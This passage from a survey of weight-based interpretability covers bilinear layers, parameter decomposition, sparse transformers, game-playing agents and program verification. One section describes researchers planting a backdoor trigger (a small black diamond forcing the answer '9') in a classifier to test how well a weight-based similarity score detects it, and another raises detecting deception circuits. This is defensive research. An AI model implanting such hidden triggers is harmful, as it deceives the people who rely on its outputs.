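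In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) avoid this by ranking each layer's directions according to their effect on the whole network. They removed about 70% of the dimensions of a three-layer house-number classifier without reducing its accuracy. The first two layers were almost linear, with about 90% of their interactions (by size) involving a constant input. This let the researchers trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to recognizable digits. They expect deeper networks to be harder to interpret.

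Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use the weights to compare networks. For quadratic functions with symmetric matrices *A* and *B*, and inputs drawn from independent standard normal distributions,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x^\top A x)(x^\top B x)\right]=2\,\mathrm{tr}(AB)+\mathrm{tr}(A)\,\mathrm{tr}(B)$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Dividing by the same quantity for each function with itself (the square root of their product) gives a similarity score. For *x*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> and *x*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>, it is 1/3. The calculation averages over infinitely many inputs without running either network, and a similar method works for several layers.

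To test this measure, they gave a house-number classifier a backdoor by training it to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. The backdoor worked 96% of the time. They then measured how clearly several similarity scores separated versions of the network from before and after this training. Comparing outputs on normal images gave a separation of 0.09. The weight-based score gave 0.24, or 0.43 for the digit 9 alone. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but a tester would have to know about the diamond first.

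Here the weights revealed something that ordinary tests nearly missed. However, the researchers had clean versions of the same network for comparison, and the score shows that the network's treatment of 9 changed but does not identify the diamond. The score also still depends on an input distribution, though a mathematical one that looks nothing like photographs of house numbers.

### The cost in performance

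| Comparison | Result for the bilinear version |
|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues, small language models | Standard gated layers reached the same loss in 6% fewer passes through the data, but about equal loss in equal time |
| Pearce and colleagues, converting a 1.1-billion-weight language model by further training | Loss about 0.05 higher after 400 million tokens |
| Dooms and colleagues, house-number classifiers with one to four layers | Accuracy 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below ReLU |

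Attention also has to change for the whole model to be a polynomial. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained language models with about 500 million weights and replaced the usual attention calculation with a product of two simpler ones. The fully bilinear version needed about 4% more batches of data to reach the same loss. Riggs estimates the difference at between 15% worse and 10% better, because the bilinear version had more weights and the speed comparison was rough. Smaller bilinear models did much worse, which Riggs attributes to settings tuned for ordinary attention.

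These drawbacks are modest, but no one in these studies trained a bilinear model anywhere near the size of a frontier model. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) says that bilinear layers lag behind the best gated layers in some settings, and proposes a compromise between the two. Researchers have also used bilinear layers in game-playing agents. But as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out, most state-of-the-art models have other nonlinear functions between their parts, so exact eigenvectors are available only for models trained or converted for the purpose. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) extends the same analysis to ordinary MLPs by replacing them with polynomial approximations. The eigenvectors are exact for the approximation, so they describe the original network only as well as the approximation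 fits it.

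## Splitting a language model's weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for suitable units among a network's weights and, unlike the eigenvector analysis of bilinear layers, works on ordinary networks. In 2026, a team led by the interpretability company Goodfire used it to split the layers of a small language model into about 10,000 working parts. The parts consist of weights, but the team found, tested and named them by running the model on text.

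### Components that most inputs don't need

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, started from the idea that a network shouldn't need everything it has learned for every input. Suppose it has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered over several layers, but on a text about tax law, one should be able to delete them without changing the output. The researchers therefore tried to write a network's weights as a sum of components, such that any one input needs only a few of them. For a matrix with two inputs and two outputs, the sum might look like this:

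$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (4, 0), the second component contributes nothing, so we can delete it. For (0, 4), we can delete the first.

Braun and colleagues require the components to add up to the original weights, with as few of them as possible needed to process each input and each one as simple as possible. Matching the network's weights is a stricter requirement than matching its outputs, because networks with different weights can behave identically.

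Their method estimated how much each component mattered from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the weights. It kept a fixed number of the top-scoring components and trained them to reproduce the network's output on their own. This recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. But every component took up as much memory as the whole network, and researchers had to guess in advance how many components an input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) also point out in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

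Bushnaq and colleagues instead split each weight matrix separately into rank-one parts, and they defined a part's importance by whether one can remove it. The later version for language models writes a matrix as

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^\top+\Delta$$

Each part measures how far its input points along *v<sub>c</sub>* and writes the result in the direction *u<sub>c</sub>*. The leftover component, Δ, is whatever the parts don't capture. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, because networks seem to implement more computations than they have units.

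### Deleting parts in any combination

For the language model, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes training a second network, the causal importance function, to estimate how important each part is at each token position. An importance of 1 means that the part has to stay. An importance of 0 means that one can remove it, wholly or partly, without changing the output. To test these estimates, the researchers multiply each part by a mask

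$$m=g+(1-g)\,r$$

where *g* is the importance and *r* can be any number from 0 to 1. If *g* is 1, the mask is always 1. If *g* is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. The leftover component always has an importance of 0, so the model should work equally well with or without it.

Training minimizes the change in the model's predictions under these masks, the importances, and the size of the leftover component. A further penalty discourages unrelated computations from sharing a part, because it is higher for one part that matters on half of all tokens than for two parts that each matter on a quarter.

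The researchers use a counterexample to show why the predictions should survive every combination of masks. Suppose we invent a separate component for every text in the training data, chosen so that the model gives the right output for that text using this component alone. We call each component important for its own text and for no other. We then add one last component, important for no text, to make the total equal the original weights. Each text now needs just one component, and the outputs match exactly, but this is only a lookup table that we could build without looking inside the model.

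A network with a single weight of 3 multiplies its input by 3. For a dataset of two inputs, the lookup table has a component of 3 for each input and a last component of −3, which add up to the original weight. If we keep only the component for the current input, the output is right. If we also switch on the supposedly irrelevant component for the other input, the weight becomes 6 and the output doubles, so the lookup table fails the any-combination requirement.

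It also exposes parts that cancel. If one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, deleting both leaves the logit unchanged, but deleting only one changes it, so both count as important. When the requirement holds, one can combine explanations of single texts. If one set of parts is enough for one text and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together work for both.

The method doesn't seem to build lookup tables in practice. In tests that varied the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

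But nobody can try every combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues drew the values of *r* at random, which worked for toy networks. In language models, a deliberate search could still find values that made the predictions worse than random. The 2026 version therefore adds adversarial masks, for which an optimizer adjusts *r* step by step to damage the predictions as much as possible.

### Results for a 67-million-parameter model

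The researchers trained the four-layer model on the Pile, a public collection of text. They decomposed 24 matrices with 28 million weights in total, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. They started with 38,912 parts, and 9,972 were in use at the end. A token position needs 205 of those 9,972 on average, or about 2%.

The table shows the model's loss when it runs on these parts without the leftover component. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

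| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each part multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing the leftover component raises the loss on this text by only 0.01. Keeping only the important parts raises it more, and the result is noticeably weaker, like a model that has completed about a tenth of its training. Random masks do less harm, probably because they leave the unimportant parts at half strength on average and because training used such masks.

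A low loss is necessary for a faithful decomposition, but the lookup table would also achieve one. Adversarial masks are a harder test:

| Steps of adversarial search | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the original model | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

The divergence is the average extra loss from using the masked model's probabilities when the original's are correct. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, the search has found a way to weaken only "unimportant" parts that leaves the model much worse than that uniform model. The search had to use the same values of *r* for all 128 texts in the test, so the result doesn't depend on a quirk of one text.

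The researchers argue that complete robustness would be too much to require. If 10,000 inactive parts each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some quantity at random, the total typically has a magnitude of about 1. Deleting all the negative contributions leaves a total of about 50, even though no single part matters.

It is unclear how much robustness is enough. The researchers suggest that it depends on which deletions people will want to make, and they think a better decomposition could withstand much more than this one. The milder damage at 20 steps shows only what a short search can find. None of these results gives a guarantee like Gross and colleagues' pessimal ablation, which was a proof about every value a part could take.

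Adversarial masks also change the explanations of single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. A search without adversarial masks for the fewest parts that predict "her" found only six. Four carry forward the information that the princess is female, and two respond to "lost" by making pronouns more likely. These six parts raise the probability of "her" to 90%, but under adversarial masks it falls below 0.05%. A search that included adversarial masks kept 150 parts, and with these the probability falls only to 44% under such masks.

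The six parts can produce "her", but they leave out the parts that suppress other answers. The researchers suspect that many published circuits are incomplete in the same way, since most methods for finding circuits don't look for the most damaging deletions. Even the 150 parts don't amount to an algorithm, because the researchers estimated how strongly the parts influence one another on this sentence but not the functions that connect them. Nobody can therefore calculate the output from their diagram.

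### How the parts depend on text

Any selection of parts is a set of weights that the same architecture could run, which isn't true of an autoencoder's features. But the choice of parts depends on the training text. The 2-by-2 matrix above shows how. Its split was convenient for inputs in which one of the two numbers is zero. If the inputs were always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), a different split would be better:

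$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Now the first component handles (1, 1) and returns zero for (1, −1), and the second does the reverse. The weights are the same as before, so we can choose between the splits only by looking at the inputs. For the language model, the researchers used about 13 billion tokens of text as inputs, a quarter of the amount they had used to train it. A mechanism that the model never uses on this text could look unimportant or end up in the leftover component.

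A component's importance is also defined only for a given input. The network that estimates it takes in the model's activations from every layer, including those at later tokens, which the model itself can't use at that point. The estimating network's published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, about 19 times as many as it helps to decompose, and nobody has interpreted that network. Deleting components tests its estimates, but each test requires running the model on text again.

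The parts' labels also come from text. For each part, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro up to 30 snippets in which the part was important and asked for a label of about eight words. A follow-up experiment at Goodfire, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, used one of these labels to choose a part to adjust. Of 16 parts related to German, only one had a label that mentioned only German. Changing the strength of that part reduced the model's German to chance level with little harm to English, and about four German tokens were enough to find the right setting. LoRA, a standard method that trains small added matrices, needed 32 tokens.

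The paper concedes that this comparison is unfair, because the decomposition and the labels had already used a lot of German text. The edit also left the model's French and Spanish almost intact, although nothing in the training protected them, while LoRA often badly damaged both. This result is more telling, and it suggests that the part corresponds to something real in the model. But the edit also damaged Italian, and a closer look at the part's examples suggested that the part wasn't purely German.

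Even the attention measure that the researchers call "static" needs some data. As in any QK circuit, the weights determine how strongly a query part and a key part interact. Say the strength is 2. If the query part reads 3 from its token and the key part reads 1 from its own, together they add 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 to the attention score. If the key part reads −1 instead, they subtract 6. The weights alone don't show which sign is typical, so the researchers took the signs from average readings on text. The measure then pointed to a query part and a key part that direct attention to recent tokens across several heads. Deleting the query part greatly reduced this attention, as expected.

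Running the method again with a different random seed gives rather different parts. If we match each part with the most similar one from another run, the average cosine similarity is 0.48 for the directions they write to and 0.52 for the directions they read from, compared with 0.13 for untrained parts. The researchers aren't sure that a single correct decomposition exists. If many are equally good, finding a part in one of them is only weak evidence that the model has exactly that unit.

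A commenter on the Alignment Forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raised another worry, that the method favors parts that matter on few tokens, while the circuits behind deception might be active most of the time. The method can find parts that are nearly always active, since the two that direct attention to recent tokens matter on more than 96% of tokens. It is unknown whether it could separate a more complicated, constantly active mechanism from everything else the model does.

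The team considers the approach more or less ready for larger models, but the amount of computation it requires is a serious obstacle. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduce this computation in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* by looking only for the parts that process chosen inputs and using one large component to handle everything else. They extracted the parts of a four-layer model that handle CSS, the language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation used for the published full decomposition. In a 12-layer model, they deleted and rewired memorized sequences with negligible side effects. With this method, the analyst decides in advance which behavior to explain, so the result provides little information about what else the model can do. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes another more scalable version, which relies more directly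 on activations.

### Single weights in sparse networks

Decomposition may be unnecessary if training already produces weights that can be understood individually. Weight-sparse transformers are language models whose training forces most weights to be exactly zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description can specify when each nonzero weight matters.

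They set one weight to zero, ran the model on text and recorded where its predictions changed most. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, then read those passages and wrote 100 short Python functions, each a guess at where the weight matters. For one weight, the winning function checked whether the current token was "import" or "from".

To see how a function is scored, suppose the model's loss is 2.3400 normally and 2.3410 without the weight. Restoring the weight only at the positions the function picks out lowers the loss to 2.3401, so the function recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring it only at the other positions gives 2.3409, or 10%. The score is the lower of 90% and 100% − 10%, which is 90%. To pass, a function must score at least 75% and pick out no more than half of all positions. The second check and the limit on positions prevent a function from passing just by picking out every position.

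The researchers split their text into 12 slices so they could write the functions using one slice and test them on others. The strictest test used ten new slices. A function passed only if its average score was high enough and reliably better than an uninformative function's.

| Model | Same slice | One new slice | Ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
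| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are shares of the nonzero weights sampled from the MLP layers. The abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns. The two story models have the same architecture, so the gap between them is good evidence that sparse training helps. Testing on new text also matters, because most of the dense models' apparent successes disappeared there. Even in the better sparse model, 85% of the sampled nonzero weights failed the strictest test.

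The pass rates partly depend on which language model writes the descriptions and on the form the descriptions take. Switching to a different writing model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. For a weight that matters inside quotation marks, the best function that used only the current token scored −0.98. Allowing functions to use up to eight previous tokens as well raised the score to 0.83.

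Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that their functions predict when a weight matters but not what it computes, and that the new slices contained the same kind of text as the old one. Their method is a very fine-grained behavioral test, because the researchers use the weights only to identify which number to set to zero and learn everything else by running the model.

It can still reveal more than a neuron's activations do. One neuron in the sparse story model responds to speech verbs such as "announced" and "whispered". Six of its weights respond to speech verbs, three lower its activation on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and seven respond to commas and periods. Someone who recorded only the neuron's activation would see only the sum of these effects.

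## Small agents that pursue targets: mazes and Sokoban

Researchers have studied small networks that play games, and describe them with words such as "goal" and "plan". Most of the evidence that these words apply came from watching a network play, recording its activations, or changing them. In one study, researchers read much of a planning procedure from the weights, but they first needed activations to learn which weights to read.

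### A mouse with two destinations

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million weights that moves a mouse through a maze. Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that leads to a numerical reward, in this case for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead.

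Mini and colleagues ran the network in about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at some point. Using three distances in each maze, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. They concluded, based only on where the mouse went, that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

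About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. The researchers moved the cheese around, inspected the grids by eye, and found 11 channels whose high activations followed the cheese. To test these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the move still changed in 11%, so the channels must also carry other information.

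When the researchers changed a single activation out of 32,768, setting one point in channel 55 to 5.5, the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured control over the mouse as the typical probability of each move along the direct path to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At those rates, the mouse would follow a ten-step path exactly only 1.3% or 2.6% of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, so Mini and colleagues think the network has other, undiscovered cheese-seeking mechanisms.

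The edits show that the channels influence the route, which a correlation could not show. But any network that responds to cheese must encode where the cheese is, even one trained to avoid it. Mini and colleagues also subtracted the difference that the cheese makes to the activations, and found that this often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the network's input. The channels look like part of a goal because the mouse moves toward the marked spot, which is again an observation of behavior. The researchers did not analyze the weights that produce these channels.

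### Plans decoded from activations

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. One type of network that plays it well, called a DRC, has three layers and runs all three in sequence three times before each move. Each pass is called a tick. The network has no built-in component for predicting what a move will do, but it solves more levels when given extra ticks before its first move. This looks like planning, although it could have another cause.

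Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define a network as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They guessed that the network would represent, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it.

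They tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that were given the 32 activations in one layer for a single square. They let the network play each level to the end, recorded what it did, and used those records as the correct answers for training the probes. A "plan" in this study is therefore a prediction of the network's own later behavior. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that were given only the board.

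Drawing the probes' predictions as arrows on the board shows paths growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Some dead-end paths later disappear. The drawings are qualitative evidence, but the arrows also became measurably more accurate over 15 extra ticks.

To test whether the arrows affect the moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They changed the activations so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route.

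| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, using the probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, using random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, using the probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, using random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the network acts on what the probes decode. It doesn't explain how the network turns one set of arrows into the next, because Bush and colleagues did not analyze the weights.

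### How the weights extend a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did analyze the weights of a network with the same design. They first examined the activations of all 96 channels and found a meaning for 75. In 59 of these, which they call path channels, a high activation at a square means that the player or a box will later move from that square in a particular direction (or, in 29 of the 59, in one of several directions). Researchers can therefore read the plan from these channels without a probe.

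Two kinds of intervention supported these labels. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous move cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the box channels changed the network's next move as intended 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes.

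Once the channels were labeled, the researchers could interpret the weights between them. The network is convolutional, so it applies the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square. Each kernel therefore describes how any square affects its neighbors. In the channels for "right", some weights extend a path forward from a box by passing activation one square to the right, and others extend a path backward from a target by passing it one square to the left.

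Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and the target is on square 6, so the player has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 5. The channel starts with activation on squares 1 and 5. After one extension, squares 1, 2, 4 and 5 are active. After two, all five are active and the path is complete. A wall in the way produces a negative activation, which the same kernels carry back along the path. This erases it, and another route can take over.

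| Step | Evidence from the weights | Evidence from running the network |
|---|---|---|
| Start paths beside boxes and targets | Kernels from the image to the path channels | Labels of the channels |
| Extend paths straight ahead or around corners | Kernels between path channels | Labels of the channels |
| Stop at targets and obstacles | | Measured contributions to the activations |
| Erase paths that hit a wall | Same kernels as for extension | Making the negative activation positive kept the path in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones |
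| Choose between routes | Negative weights between different directions | Deleting these weights left both routes active in a test level |
| Turn the plan into a move | | Editing the channels that hold the next move changed it 98.9% to 99.7% of the time |

The evidence for the first step resembles the token tables for attention-only transformers. The layers that process the image have no nonlinear functions, so Taufeeque and colleagues could combine these layers' kernels with the next kernel into a single 9-by-9 kernel. The combined kernel shows which colors start a path, and in the game's color code brown means a box and red means a target.

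The researchers also used data in less obvious ways to interpret the weights. Each channel's grid can be offset from the board by a square or two, and they found these offsets by fitting the activations. Without knowing the offsets, it is hard to tell what a kernel between two channels does. They also used ablation to decide which parts of the network they could ignore. Their clearest pictures of the kernels are averages, whereas many individual kernels are shifted or include an extra square or two.

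The analysis led to a useful repair. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones its paths faded before they connected. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the plan by 1.2 raised the largest zigzag level it could solve from 15-by-15 to 25-by-25. (The network's last layer fits only the original board size, so a probe had to choose the moves.)

Reading the kernels also helped explain how the network chooses between routes. The kernels extend a path only one square at a time, so short routes usually win because they connect first. The network could also have learned to value short routes themselves, since training deducts 0.1 points for each move. To separate the two explanations, Taufeeque and colleagues set the activations by hand so that a route of 13 squares and one of 7 both needed two more squares to connect. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route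 needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. On ordinary levels the network would have seemed to prefer short routes, and reading the kernels gave the researchers a reason to test this directly.

Taufeeque and colleagues say their network shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The evidence for an internal search is strong, but the account of what guides it doesn't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. The detailed analysis covers one network, although four others trained from different random seeds had similar path channels and kernels.

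### Bilinear agents and the cheese

In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained bilinear networks that performed about as well as ordinary ones in four games, including a maze with a mouse and cheese. The researchers could split the weights of each convolutional layer into eigenvectors, which they call eigenfilters because the filters slide across the maze, but they first had to choose which output to split.

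Each single channel they chose had only two eigenfilters. This follows from the architecture, because a channel multiplies two weighted sums and any such product is a difference of two squares. They also found that keeping the top two eigenfilters per channel fully preserved the mouse's performance, which was guaranteed because those two make up the whole channel.

Splitting the layer toward the cheese gave more information but required a probe, which Oozeer and colleagues trained on 4,000 mazes, half of them with cheese at one fixed position. They broke the probe into components and used the largest, which accounted for 30% of the probe's variance, as the output to split. The top positive eigenfilter responded most strongly to the cheese but also to other patterns. The top negative one reduced the response to those patterns, and together the two act as a cheese detector. The paper's ablations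 don't remove this detector, so they don't show whether the mouse needs it.

The researchers didn't need a probe to decompose the last layer into eigenvectors for each of the mouse's moves. Keeping only the top eigenvector for each move left the success rate near 100%. They found these eigenvectors from the weights and confirmed their importance by running the network. But they don't say which maze features the eigenvectors detect, and they report significant difficulty interpreting such units without data.

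### Where the goal claims came from

| | Mini and colleagues | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues | Oozeer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Behavior: the mouse sometimes passes up the cheese | Behavior: extra ticks help | Activations: probes had found plans | Behavior: the mouse finds the cheese |
| Localization | Activations: 11 channels | Activations: probes | Activations for channels, weights for kernels | Activations for the probe, weights for the eigenfilters |
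| Confirmation | Intervention: moving the marked spot | Intervention: forcing the long route | Intervention: editing channels and deleting kernels | Activations for the cheese, intervention for the moves |
| Label | "Goal": behavior | "Plan": behavior | "Path": activations and behavior | "Cheese": activations in labeled mazes |

None of these studies reached its claim from the weights alone. The Sokoban analysis could perhaps come closest to doing so. Someone who knew the color code and which output stands for which move could trace the kernels forward from the image and backward from the moves. If the two traces met, they would show that activation spreads from boxes and targets until a path connects, and that the player follows the path. That would justify the word "plan" without running the network. But it would require working through the network's nonlinear functions, and Taufeeque and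 colleagues looked at the activations instead.

The mouse is a harder case, but evidence from the weights would be most valuable there. In the training mazes, going to the cheese and going to the top right almost coincide, so tests on similar mazes could hardly distinguish the two tendencies. A better behavioral test, with the cheese in a new place, did separate them. Nobody in these studies tried to find the corner tendency in the weights. An analyst with no reason to suspect it would have had to notice it among 3.5 million parameters.

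### Language models that read agents' weights

In 2026, Takehi and colleagues gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra the weights of four game-playing networks, and it named all four games. Naming a game comes close to naming an objective. Ahmed points out, though, that the prompt said what each input channel represented, including which one held "reward targets". The weights could show how the network responds to that channel, but the channel's meaning came from the prompt.

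Kundu's Atari tests gave no such labels. Claude Opus 5.5 still recognized Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road, because every move that included "up" had a positive bias in the output layer. One can read this tendency directly from the weights, given the list of moves.

Kundu also asked Claude to repair two failing networks in a single reply. Both had success rates of 0%. After Claude's edits, one drove a car up a hill 100% of the time, and the other landed a spacecraft 85.6% of the time. The edited networks implement well-known textbook controllers, so Claude may have relied more on its knowledge of the tasks than on an understanding of the original networks.

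*Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) studies recurrent networks with 1,218 weights that play repeated games against an opponent. A midsize open language model had to work out each network's strategy from its weights, as a set of states and rules for moving between them. It succeeded in 62 of 66 replies, which Crayton checked against every sequence of opponent moves up to ten rounds. But when Crayton altered a network's output in one place, the model repaired only 4 of 18 networks. Even a correct set of rules may not reveal an objective, since a player might copy the opponent's last move to maximize its own score or to punish cheating.

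According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that GPT-6 Astra could reliably read networks of 353 weights without tools, but did worse on networks of 3,457. The maze network is about a thousand times larger than the 3,457-weight networks.

AI systems that can also run a network have done better on larger agents. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the research question from Bush and colleagues' paper, but withheld the paper's findings and web access. On average, the agents rediscovered 8.3 of 11 findings. They did best on what probes can decode and less well on how the network builds its plans. They did not discover that the network plans from both ends, which Taufeeque and colleagues had traced to the kernels.

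## Software verification: what a proof about code does and does not replace

People were proving facts about programs long before anyone tried to do so with trained weights. Program verification means stating precisely what a program should do and then proving from its code that it does. As McCarthy (1989) recounts in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, Alan Turing proved a small program correct in the late 1940s. Since then, researchers have verified compilers and operating systems, and others have tried hard to break them. The results of those attempts give a fair idea of which errors a proof removes.

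### A sorting routine with a bad specification

A program's specification is a statement of what the program should do. For a routine that sorts numbers, the specification might be "No number in the output is smaller than the one before it."

Insertion sort, a common method for putting numbers in order, starts with an empty list. It puts each input number in front of the first larger number already in the list, or at the end if there is none. An empty list is in order, and each insertion keeps an ordered list in order. So we know, without running the program, that the output is in order for every possible input.

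A routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list also meets this specification, as does one that turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. The specification should also have required the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning the same numbers, each as often as before. Insertion sort meets this requirement too, because each step adds exactly one input number and removes nothing.

A single test on 3, 1, 2 would expose both bad routines. Checking their proofs would not, because the proofs are valid.

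Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that one can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, calls this an obvious fact, which it is for any program with too many inputs to try. A proof can show the absence of bugs, but only those that the specification rules out.

### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that verification could never give people much confidence in software. Even in mathematics, they said, a proof alone doesn't establish that a theorem is true. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalize it and use the result. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued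 that nobody would do this for proofs about programs because such proofs are long, tedious and shallow.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) describes an imaginary programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". The paper predicts that this message will never appear for real-life programs.

Some practitioners were delighted by the paper. In *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Pomerantz, a manager, reported enjoying an article in the journal for the first time since 1973. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also replied, in another *Letter to the Editor* (1979). In a later summary of that reply, he credited the paper with excellent observations but objected that it compared sensible engineering with only the most naive kind of verification.

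The prediction was wrong. The operating system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C, and Donaldson puts the proof that the code meets its specification at about 165,000 lines. People don't have to read the proof, because a proof checker, a program that accepts only valid steps, checks it.

Relying on a machine-checked proof means trusting the checker. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof that the popular checker Lean displayed as correct because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1.

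Another objection from De Millo and colleagues has held up better. What people want from a program is informal and the specification is formal, so the step between them has to be informal too, and no proof can cover it. They added that real specifications are rarely as tidy as the one for sorting, and gave the example of the French national railroad's payroll, which involved more than 3,000 pay rates. They also thought a proof was valuable only if the specification and the program had been derived independently, but in practice programmers keep changing each to fit the other.

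### Programs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that logic alone can't establish what a physical machine running a program will do. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

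Ten researchers replied in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989) that Fetzer was attacking a straw man, since nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. They also pointed out that people had applied verification to compilers, operating systems and hardware, and they called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer answered that proofs about physical systems are only "relative", because they rest on premises knowable only from experience.

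In a mailing-list post titled *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) gives a much shorter refutation of the claim that verifying programs is impossible. If a specification is true of everything, one logical step proves that any program meets it. This refutes the literal claim, but such a specification is an extreme version of the bad sorting specification, and proving that a program meets it gives nobody a reason to trust the program.

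A proof establishes that if the machine behaves as described, the program meets its specification. I don't think the two sides disagreed much about this. Whether the machine behaves as described is an empirical question, which people answer by testing.

### Where testers found the remaining bugs

Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, provide some of the best evidence. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

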